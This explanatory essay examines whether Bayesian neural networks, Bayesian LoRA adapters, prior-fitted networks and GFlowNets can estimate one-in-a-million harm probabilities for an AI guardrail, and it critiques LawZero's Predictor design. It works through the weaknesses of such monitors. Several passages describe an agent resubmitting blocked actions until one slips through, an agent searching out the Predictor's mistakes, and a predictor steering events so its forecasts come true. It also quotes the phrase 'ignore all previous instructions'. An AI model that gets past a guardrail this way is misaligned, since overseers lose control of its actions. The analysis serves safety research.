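Izmailov and colleagues wanted to know how a Bayesian neural network behaves when the approximation is as accurate as available computing power allows. They ran HMC on 512 of Google's AI chips, using an image network with roughly 270,000 weights. Three separate runs, or chains, each produced 290 samples, of which they discarded the first 50. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the full training set of 40,960 images. In total, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Wenzel and colleagues trained a similar network conventionally in 200 passes, so the same computation would cover about 300,000 ordinary training runs.

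| Method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same top answer as HMC, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0%, between chains |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One conventional network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

HMC was the most accurate on normal images. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, it was no better than a single conventional network and clearly worse than the ensemble. This is a problem for a guardrail, because Bayesian uncertainty is most needed in unfamiliar cases. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising images from a different dataset. When the unfamiliar images showed house numbers, HMC was less confident about them than about familiar images 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble and 99% for a method designed for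 this task.

The ensemble also matched HMC's predictions more closely than variational inference did, even though many researchers had regarded ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative. Izmailov and colleagues compared one HMC chain with the other two and found that they put about 7% of the probability on different classes, averaged over the images. The disagreement is probably much smaller for images that are easy to classify, but 7% is 70,000 times the guardrail's threshold. Izmailov's team adds that nobody can be sure such a sampler has converged, since it may have missed a region that contains most of the posterior.

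Sampling now takes much less computation than it did then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that once training has found good starting points, sampling takes about as long as the training did. Their examples include image networks with 11 million and 73 million weights, and a version of the language model Llama 3 in which 218 million of the 8 billion weights were sampled. In the Llama experiment, a score for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, while the model became slightly worse at predicting English.

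The computational burden has moved to prediction, because every stored sample is a network that has to run on each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one network. They argue that an organisation able to train a model like GPT-5 could also afford to store several copies of it. This is a fair point about storage, but a guardrail that checks a million actions a day with 1,000 samples each would have to run a large model a billion times a day.

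### Small adapters for large language models

For language models, most researchers keep the original weights fixed and apply Bayesian methods to an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix, and fine-tuning changes only B and A. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a 3,584 × 3,584 weight matrix has about 12.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 57,344.

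BLoB, a variational method, learns a variance for each number in A, which increases the number of trainable parameters by about 40%. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reduces the random part to eight numbers per adapted layer, placed between B and A. This adds only about 1,000 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, and the paper also applies the method to a 32-billion-parameter model. The method adds so few parameters because it considers far fewer theories. The sampled models differ only in how strongly they apply the same eight adjustments in each layer.

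A training algorithm called IVON gets its variances almost for free. It works much like AdamW, the standard algorithm for training language models, which already keeps a running scale for each weight. IVON sets the variance of each weight to

1 / (λ(h + δ)),

where h is the curvature of the training loss for that weight, δ is a small constant that comes from the prior, and λ is the amount of data that the posterior should assume. If a small change in a weight would greatly worsen the fit, h is large and the variance is small. Setting λ above the true number of examples makes the posterior colder, which can make training more stable.

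Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, compared these methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The figures are averages over six sets of commonsense and reading questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, one adapter | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
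| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

All three Bayesian methods greatly reduced the expected calibration error, and IVON also improved accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in this error of up to 84% for models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual computation for training an adapter. Other researchers have used IVON for different tasks with little extra computation. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images and can decline to answer. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON's random variation to help language models try more varied solutions during reinforcement learning.

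Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to a trained adapter, searching for the largest amount that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. This is convenient, but the developer chooses the tolerance, so the spread of the "posterior" depends on that choice at least as much as on the evidence.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Papamarkou and colleagues make the general case for this research. In January 2024, they asked two chatbots whether "osmium tetroxide" was the right name for a formula that describes sulfuric acid. Both said yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. A system that estimated its uncertainty well could pass such questions to a person. Bayesian methods can also use prior knowledge when data are scarce, and they don't require exchangeable cases, as conformal prediction does. But Papamarkou and colleagues call scalability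 the major obstacle, and they leave open whether any computationally practical Bayesian method can beat deep ensembles.

Sceptics reply that a developer can get the same calibration with much less effort. The best test of this is *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which compared the main adapter methods on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On a set of science questions often used in earlier papers, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. Temperature scaling changes one number, whereas most of the Bayesian methods run the whole model ten times for each answer. The Laplace method avoids the ten runs but needs far more memory as models grow. The paper suggests that temperature scaling is probably the simpler option for anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

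The Bayesian methods did better than an ordinary adapter with few training examples, but all the methods gave similar results as the training set grew. On medical images with heavy added noise, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian ones became less confident. Temperature scaling was also competitive on these images. The Bayesian methods had their clearest advantage in a test where the model's uncertainty determined which examples people should label next.

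The best argument for Bayesian methods in these results is that they help most when relevant examples are few, as they always will be for a guardrail against severe harms. But the standard test sets are far too small to show whether this benefit extends to rare events. The six used with Llama-3.2-3B contain about 300 to 3,300 questions each, so a model that gave far too little probability to one answer in 10,000 would probably look perfect on all of them.

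### What ten samples miss

Suppose a developer could draw perfect samples from the exact posterior. One hypothesis, represented by a group of weight settings, has a posterior probability of 10^-3 and gives an action a 0.1 probability of harm. All other settings give the action zero probability of harm. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 10^-3 × 0.1 = 10^-4, a hundred times the threshold c, so the guardrail should block the action.

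The chance that none of ten samples belongs to the hypothesis is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The estimate is then zero, and the guardrail allows the action. In the remaining 1% of cases, usually only one of the ten samples belongs to the hypothesis, and the estimate is 0.1/10 = 0.01, a hundred times too high. The estimates are right on average, but each one is either zero or at least a hundred times too high.

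If the guardrail draws new samples for every action, an agent can resubmit a blocked action and will probably get it through. If the guardrail stores ten samples and reuses them, there is a 99% chance that none of them represents the hypothesis, in which case the guardrail misses this danger in every action it checks.

It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including the hypothesis at least once. A less probable hypothesis, with a weight of 10^-5 and a harm probability of 0.1, is still enough on its own to bring an estimate up to c, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300,000 samples. If a hypothesis predicts harm with certainty, a weight of 10^-6 is enough, and the same chance of finding it takes about three million samples.

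A guardrail could save samples by drawing more of them only when the decision is close. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) proposes rules for when to stop. In its test on images from 100 classes, drawing about 49 samples per image on average gave the same top answer as a large reference average 99.8% of the time. Doing as well with a fixed number of samples would have taken 136 per image. The paper also gives a rule for deciding whether a probability is above a threshold, but does not test it in these experiments. The rule relies on running bets, like the method of Khosravi and Huo. At a threshold of 10^-6, it therefore needs at least about three million samples to clear a single action with 95% confidence, even if every sampled network puts the risk at zero. Each sample is a run of the model, which is harmless, unlike the three million trials the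 developer wanted Bayesian methods to avoid, but a million actions a day would require at least about three trillion runs a day.

We can infer almost nothing about this problem from the improvements in average calibration, because losing the hypothesis changes the estimate by only 0.0001, while the adapter methods reduced the ECE by about 0.09 to 0.13. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that estimating tail probabilities takes more samples than estimating an average, and possibly different ones.

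A developer could search for the missing hypotheses directly, by training networks to fit the data while predicting as much harm as possible. Finding one would be a good reason for the guardrail to refer the action to a person, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to assign that network a probability of 10^-3 or 10^-12. A single setting of the weights has zero probability in a continuous distribution, so the developer would have to measure how much of the posterior makes similar predictions, which requires the integral that nobody can compute. Drawing more samples can't make up for a bad approximation either. A Gaussian around one trained network gives practically no probability to a distant group of settings, however probable they are under the true posterior.

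### A prior over weights

The arguments for a Bayesian guardrail also assumed a prior over theories of the world, for example one that favours theories with short descriptions. A Bayesian neural network instead has a prior over weights, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. This implies a prior over the functions the network can compute, but that implied prior is hard to determine. An engineer may believe that commands involving backups are riskier than commands that only read files, but can't express this as a belief about the five-billionth weight. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes this as a basic limitation, because people can't interpret individual weights and so can't design informative priors for them.

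Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior made little difference in practice. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies of 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%. They concluded that the network's architecture matters more than the prior over its weights. This is reassuring for tasks like classifying film reviews, where about 20,000 labelled examples can outweigh a poor prior. There are no such examples for a harm that has never happened, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior and the architecture, which nobody chose with that harm in mind.

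With adapters, the original model in effect becomes part of the prior. Every sample adds a small adjustment to the same billions of fixed weights, which were trained to predict text. The samples can differ in how they apply what the model learned, but are unlikely to differ on something it never learned. If the training text never mentioned that a certain command also wipes the backups, 10,000 sampled adapters will probably all rate the command as safe.

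## Training a network to report posterior probabilities

A Bayesian neural network does most of its computation when it receives a question. Amortized inference moves this computation into training. A developer trains one network to output the posterior probability directly, or to draw good samples from the posterior, and each answer then takes only one or a few runs of the network. The training may require a great deal of compute, but a guardrail that screens a million actions a day spreads it over all of them.

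### Learning an average in advance

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains the idea with an average that has too many terms to compute:

S(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y).

For a guardrail, x would be the proposed action together with the data, y a theory, p(y | x) the theory's posterior weight, and R(x, y) the harm probability it predicts. The trainer repeatedly draws an x and a y and adjusts the network's output Ŝ(x) to reduce

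(Ŝ(x) − R(x, y))².

For any x, the expected squared error is smallest when the network's output equals the average of R, so a perfectly trained network returns S(x) in a single pass. If it generalises well, it also does so for actions that were not in its training data.

In the previous section's example, a hypothesis with a posterior weight of 10^-3 gave an action a 0.1 probability of harm, and ten samples missed the hypothesis 99% of the time. A billion training samples would include such a hypothesis about a million times, so the network could learn the correct average of 10^-4. But squared error pushes the network only weakly toward that average, since a network that outputs zero has an expected error only 0.1% above the minimum. The logarithmic score works better because its penalty grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

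The harder problem is that the trainer needs samples of y from the posterior, which nobody can draw for a rich set of theories.

### Learning from simulated datasets

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks, which need samples only from the prior. The trainer draws a theory from the prior, uses it to simulate a dataset, hides one outcome, and has the network predict that outcome from the rest. The trainer repeats this millions of times, with a new theory each time. Among simulated datasets that look the same, the share that came from each theory equals that theory's posterior weight. A network therefore gets the best expected log score by returning the posterior predictive probability, and training it doesn't require anyone to calculate a posterior. The method works well for small tables of data.

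This approach also helps with rare harms. The simulator has access to the exact probability of harm under the theory it drew, so the trainer can use that probability as the target instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million event to happen in the simulation.

The network gets little or no training on theories that the prior makes rare. Under a prior that halves a theory's weight with every extra bit, a 30-bit theory appears in about one simulated dataset in a billion, and a 1,000-bit theory will in practice never appear. If the real world follows such a theory, the network's answer depends entirely on how well it generalises from simpler ones, and the argument about the best log score doesn't show that it will generalise well. The trainer would also have to write a simulator for a world that contains offices, hospitals and the internet.

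### Sampling in proportion to a score

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, require only a score for each theory that is proportional to its posterior probability. The theory's prior times the probability of the data under that theory is such a score, and is easy to compute for one theory at a time. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021 for tasks such as designing molecules, where researchers want many different good candidates instead of a single best one.

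A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a text word by word, and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score R. Suppose "it rained" has a score of 1 and "it rained heavily" has a score of 3. A network that has written "it rained" should then add "heavily" and stop three times as often as it stops at once. If A is the shorter text and B the longer one, the condition is

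q(go from A to B, then stop) / q(stop at A) = R(B) / R(A).

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The total over all theories, which nobody can compute, cancels out of the ratio, as it does in the sampling algorithms.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses GFlowNet training to teach a 6-billion-parameter model to pick a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left the skew, because every valid number received the same reward. GFlowNet training cut the relative entropy between the model's choices and a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

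That is an excellent result, but a guardrail with the same relative entropy could still be unsafe. A sampler that omits outcomes with total probability ε, and is otherwise perfect, has a relative entropy of −ln(1 − ε), or about ε. It could omit theories with a combined weight of nearly 10^-4, a hundred times the guardrail's threshold, and score as well as this one did. The random-number task could not reveal such an omission, because every number has a probability of about 1%.

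Hu and colleagues also apply the method to reasoning. They treat the steps between a question and its answer as a hidden variable, and train the model to sample steps according to their posterior probability given the question and answer. On sums with a simple calculator, the gains were large:

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers, more than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
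| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

A GFlowNet trained on 10 labelled examples reached 71.4% accuracy at telling opinions from facts in film reviews, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate.

*Proof Flow* (2024) uses GFlowNets to search for formal proofs, and notes that Monte Carlo methods could draw similar samples but would have to repeat the computation at every use. Neither *Proof Flow* nor the paper by Hu and colleagues measures rare events. Hu and colleagues say that their method does not fix miscalibration, since the language model supplies the scores. If the model is wrong about which commands are dangerous, even a perfect sampler will reproduce the mistake.

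### Theories that training never tries

A GFlowNet learns only from the objects sampled during training. If it initially generates a particular theory once in 10^12 attempts, a billion training samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. The training loss doesn't detect this, because it only compares the objects the network produced with each other. The ratios between their probabilities can be correct even when a whole group of theories is missing.

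Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing the network's own samples with more random ones and with stored examples from earlier in training. For the sums, they also supplied 50 worked solutions at the start. They describe exploration as an open problem, especially when the hidden steps are complex. A developer could likewise supply known accident scenarios to a guardrail's network, which would help with dangers people have already thought of.

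### Do language models already do this?

Ordinary language models are trained similarly to prior-fitted networks. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents, each written under different hidden circumstances. It can then pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Several papers have argued that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference. If so, a developer could get posterior probabilities by putting the evidence in the prompt.

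Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test this with the martingale property, a condition that every Bayesian must meet on exchangeable data. A forecast for a later case must stay the same, on average, when the forecaster first imagines the cases in between, because imagined cases contain no new information. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 15 of 50 tosses. Starting from equal weight on every possible bias, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 16/52 chance of heads, or 30.8%. If the forecaster imagines one more toss, the estimate rises to 17/53 after heads and falls to 16/53 after tails. Weighted by the chances of heads and tails, these estimates average exactly 16/52.

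The researchers gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families a series of coin tosses, had them continue it many times, and compared the results with a Bayesian model's. Given 50 tosses, most models passed when they added 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when they added 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a simple task about patients' symptoms, written in words.

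A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin also shrinks at a known rate as tosses accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than this, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is right for exact Bayesian inference in these models, all from 2023 or earlier, but newer models may come closer.

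If a guardrail lacks the martingale property, its estimate could drift when it reasons through imagined cases, or change with the order of the evidence. Passing a test for the property would prove little, because a model that gives every action a 10^-9 chance of harm, whatever the evidence, would also pass. It behaves like a Bayesian whose prior was certain of that probability from the start.

### Facts and claims in LawZero's design

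LawZero wants to build the Bayesian target into training from the beginning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a network called the Predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The paper mostly lists requirements for the system and leaves open how to meet several of them.

One requirement is that an automated process rewrite every record in the training data as either a fact or a claim that somebody made. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, rather than presenting this as a fact. Whether the claim is true remains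 a hidden variable, to which the Predictor must assign a probability.

For a guardrail, the Predictor should estimate what a command will do, whereas a model that imitates text will estimate what people would say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the more probable explanations of what people write because one fact can account for many reports. If a chemical compound has some property, that explains why papers by different people in different languages report it. But a shared mistake can also account for many reports. If every manual says that a command is safe, the command may be safe, or all the manuals may have copied the same error. The data can separate these explanations only if they also contain evidence about what the command did.

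The distinction should also make the Predictor harder to manipulate. According to LawZero, the system would record the prompt "ignore all previous instructions" only as the fact that somebody wrote those words.

The Predictor's answers can affect the world, as when a price forecast moves the market. The system therefore searches for an answer that remains correct after its release. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain always differs from the forecast, so no such answer exists, and the system would choose the answer that comes closest to being correct.

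### The Predictor and the Explainer

The training target is the exact posterior over an enormous set of theories, including causal models written as computer programs of any length. Bengio and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the set contains the true theory, on the grounds that programs can express every known scientific theory. They require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query, but they do not choose one. They cite an early implementation of the approach, a 2022 paper by Tristan Deleu and colleagues that used a GFlowNet to sample possible networks of cause and effect.

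A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements about hidden facts that bear on a question. For a command that deletes files, it might propose "the backups are on the same disk". The system draws true or false for each statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm given those values, and averages the estimates over several draws. People can read the statements, which makes the answer easier to check.

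This division of labour could help with rare dangers, but not if the system only samples. Suppose the backups have a 10^-3 chance of being on the same disk, and harm has a probability of 0.1 if they are and zero otherwise. Ten random draws would usually miss this danger, just as ten sampled networks did. If the system instead calculates both cases and weights them by their probabilities, it gets 10^-3 × 0.1 = 10^-4 from two queries. With 20 relevant true-or-false statements there are about a million combinations, so it would have to choose which to calculate. If the Explainer never proposes the statement about the backups, the average leaves that danger out unless the Predictor already allows for it.

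### Epistemic caution at one in a million

The paper's main accuracy result is about confident mistakes. For a level ρ, let Q be the Predictor's estimate and P_n the exact posterior probability. A failure near zero occurs when

Q < ρ/2 and P_n > ρ,

and there is a matching condition near one. The Predictor has "epistemic caution" if the share of failures among the queries it receives in use tends to zero with more training, for every ρ.

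For the guardrail, ρ has to be about 10^-6. Caution at ρ = 1% would not help, because an estimate of 10^-9 for an action with a posterior harm probability of 0.9% would not count as a failure. With ρ = 10^-6, if the guardrail allows only actions with an estimate below 5 × 10^-7, every allowed action outside the failure set has a posterior harm probability of at most 10^-6.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from one assumption. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the difference between Q and P_n falls below a shrinking limit δ on a share of queries that tends to one. A failure requires a difference of more than ρ/2, so once δ is below ρ/2, failures can occur only on the remaining queries. The error must therefore be below five percentage points for ρ = 10%, but below 5 × 10^-7 for ρ = 10^-6. The best calibration error on Prophet Arena, 0.03,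 was 60,000 times as large as this second limit. Errors in estimates of probabilities near zero can be much smaller than the average error, but nobody has shown that they are that small.

A limit on relative error would be more useful here. If the Predictor's estimate were never less than half the posterior probability, there would be no failures near zero at any level. The paper does not assume such a limit, and training may not produce one unless the objective penalizes errors in ratios.

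The share of queries on which the Predictor fails matters as well. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions have a posterior harm probability of 10%, and the rest are practically harmless. A Predictor that returns 10^-9 for everything fails on only 0.01% of the queries, but the guardrail would let through all 100 dangerous actions, with an expected ten harms a day. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. An agent that tries one action after another until one passes will make those queries more common.

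They also propose a safety margin. If the error is at most δ, an estimate below 10^-6 − δ guarantees a posterior probability below 10^-6. With δ = 0.001 this is impossible, since the estimate would have to be negative. The guardrail could then guarantee a limit no smaller than about 0.001, which allows up to 1,000 expected harms a day. Setting the margin also requires knowing δ, which nobody can measure because nobody can compute the posterior.

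The log-odds rule compares the probability of harm with and without an answer, so an error that multiplies both estimates by the same factor cancels out. If the correct figures are 10^-4 with the answer and 10^-5 without it, but the Predictor returns 10^-6 and 10^-7, the difference in log-odds is still 2.3. But if only the estimate with the answer is 100 times too low, a dangerous answer will appear to reduce the risk.

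### The safety theorem

The paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, even before the estimates are accurate. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm, calculated under the exact posterior, by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers.

A predictor might learn to influence the world so that its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result correctly, which he can do by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. The design therefore forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases an answer. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and is not rewarded for causing the outcomes it forecasts.

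A stricter version of this rule requires training to treat two futures alike if the prior does not distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of each move depends partly on the released forecast. A Predictor that obeys the rule cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because that would treat up and down differently. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that treats up and down alike. In the paper, the rule applies to the training process, and a partly trained Predictor may break it by accident.

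The theorem groups Predictors into bands with a similar training loss. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C_bad be the largest factor by which training can raise the share in a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in 10^12 is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 10^-9. The proof only adds up the bands, so the guarantee depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either factor directly.

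They argue that R_shell would be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

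Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network's errors, because the same weights produce all its answers. If 1% of the Predictors have learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that misconception can cause all 10,000 errors in each of them, and the share of Predictors that make all these errors is then 1%. The theorem would count these Predictors as dangerous, although they have no hidden goal.

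The paper's appendix supports the claim with geometry. Suppose a Predictor's errors on a million queries point in a random direction, and 10,000 of the queries matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the total squared error falls on those 10,000, and a much larger share is extraordinarily unlikely. When the probabilities are small, however, a much smaller share may be dangerous. Estimating 10^-6 instead of 10^-4 on all 10,000 queries adds a total squared error of only 0.0001, while being off by three percentage points on each of the million queries gives a total of 900. The dangerous errors therefore need only about a ten-millionth of the total, far less than the 1% expected by chance. They would all have to be underestimates, which would be unusual for random errors, but a single misconception can cause this. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the argument is weaker when the dangerous errors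 barely affect the training loss, and they require training to give safety questions substantial weight.

The log-odds rule is also a problem early in training. A network that has learned very little may give harm the same probability whether or not the system acts, so the difference in log-odds is zero and the guardrail approves everything. This does little damage if the system only answers questions, because its answers are nearly useless. But if the rule screens a capable chatbot or agent, the guardrail approves whatever that system proposes. A band full of such networks could push R_shell close to 1, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The plain rule p > c is safer in this respect, since a network that gave every action a 50% probability of harm would block them all.

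The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This still leaves open how close the Predictor gets to the posterior with realistic computing power.

### Honest mistakes and the replies to them

LawZero says that its safety case does not cover "one-off honest mistakes", which may be the main danger for a guardrail that screens an agent's actions. One approved command might be enough to shut down part of a power grid, so a single underestimate of the risk could allow the harm. If 1% of Predictors would make that error, R_shell is at least 1% for that harm. An agent can also coordinate errors itself, by searching for ones that the Predictor makes for reasons unrelated to the harm. The paper leaves adversarial queries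 and the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is impossible. On accuracy, they say that their guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Until then, the Explainer should reduce the error, and the system should use cautious thresholds and refuse to answer when it is very uncertain. This approach is sensible when the Predictor's output reflects its uncertainty. But if the Predictor has missed the one theory under which an action is harmful, it will report a tiny probability of harm with no sign of uncertainty.

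On safety, they reply that a poor approximation does not give the Predictor a reason to steer the world, which is a good answer to the fear of hidden goals. They add that errors would show up as a higher training loss or greater uncertainty. This is much less reassuring for small probabilities, because underestimating one a hundredfold adds little to most losses.

### Tests, criticism and results so far

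The paper proposes testing whether the Predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". It also proposes fine-tuning an existing language model with the new data and objective and comparing it with the original. In LawZero's design, the Predictor is trained from scratch, but fine-tuning would provide early evidence with fewer resources.

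To test the theorem, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers sample 300 Predictors from a band and none is dangerous, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the Predictors in that band are dangerous. To support a limit of one in a million, they would need to sample about three million.

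It would also be useful to test the Predictor in artificial worlds small enough to compute the posterior exactly, like the exploding bandit but with much rarer explosions. Researchers could then compare its estimates with correct probabilities near 10^-6 by measuring their ratio. A failure would be informative and take little effort to find, but success would not prove that the method works in the real world.

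Published criticism has mostly concerned the general idea. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay about Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, argues that the method would fall short in theory and practice, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also expresses doubt that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this last objection, because the Predictor can reason about the effects of its own released answers.

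There is little evidence yet from working systems. In July 2026, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and was seeking government money, partly for computing power. In late November, the publications on LawZero's research page included explanations of the design and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Predictor. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*
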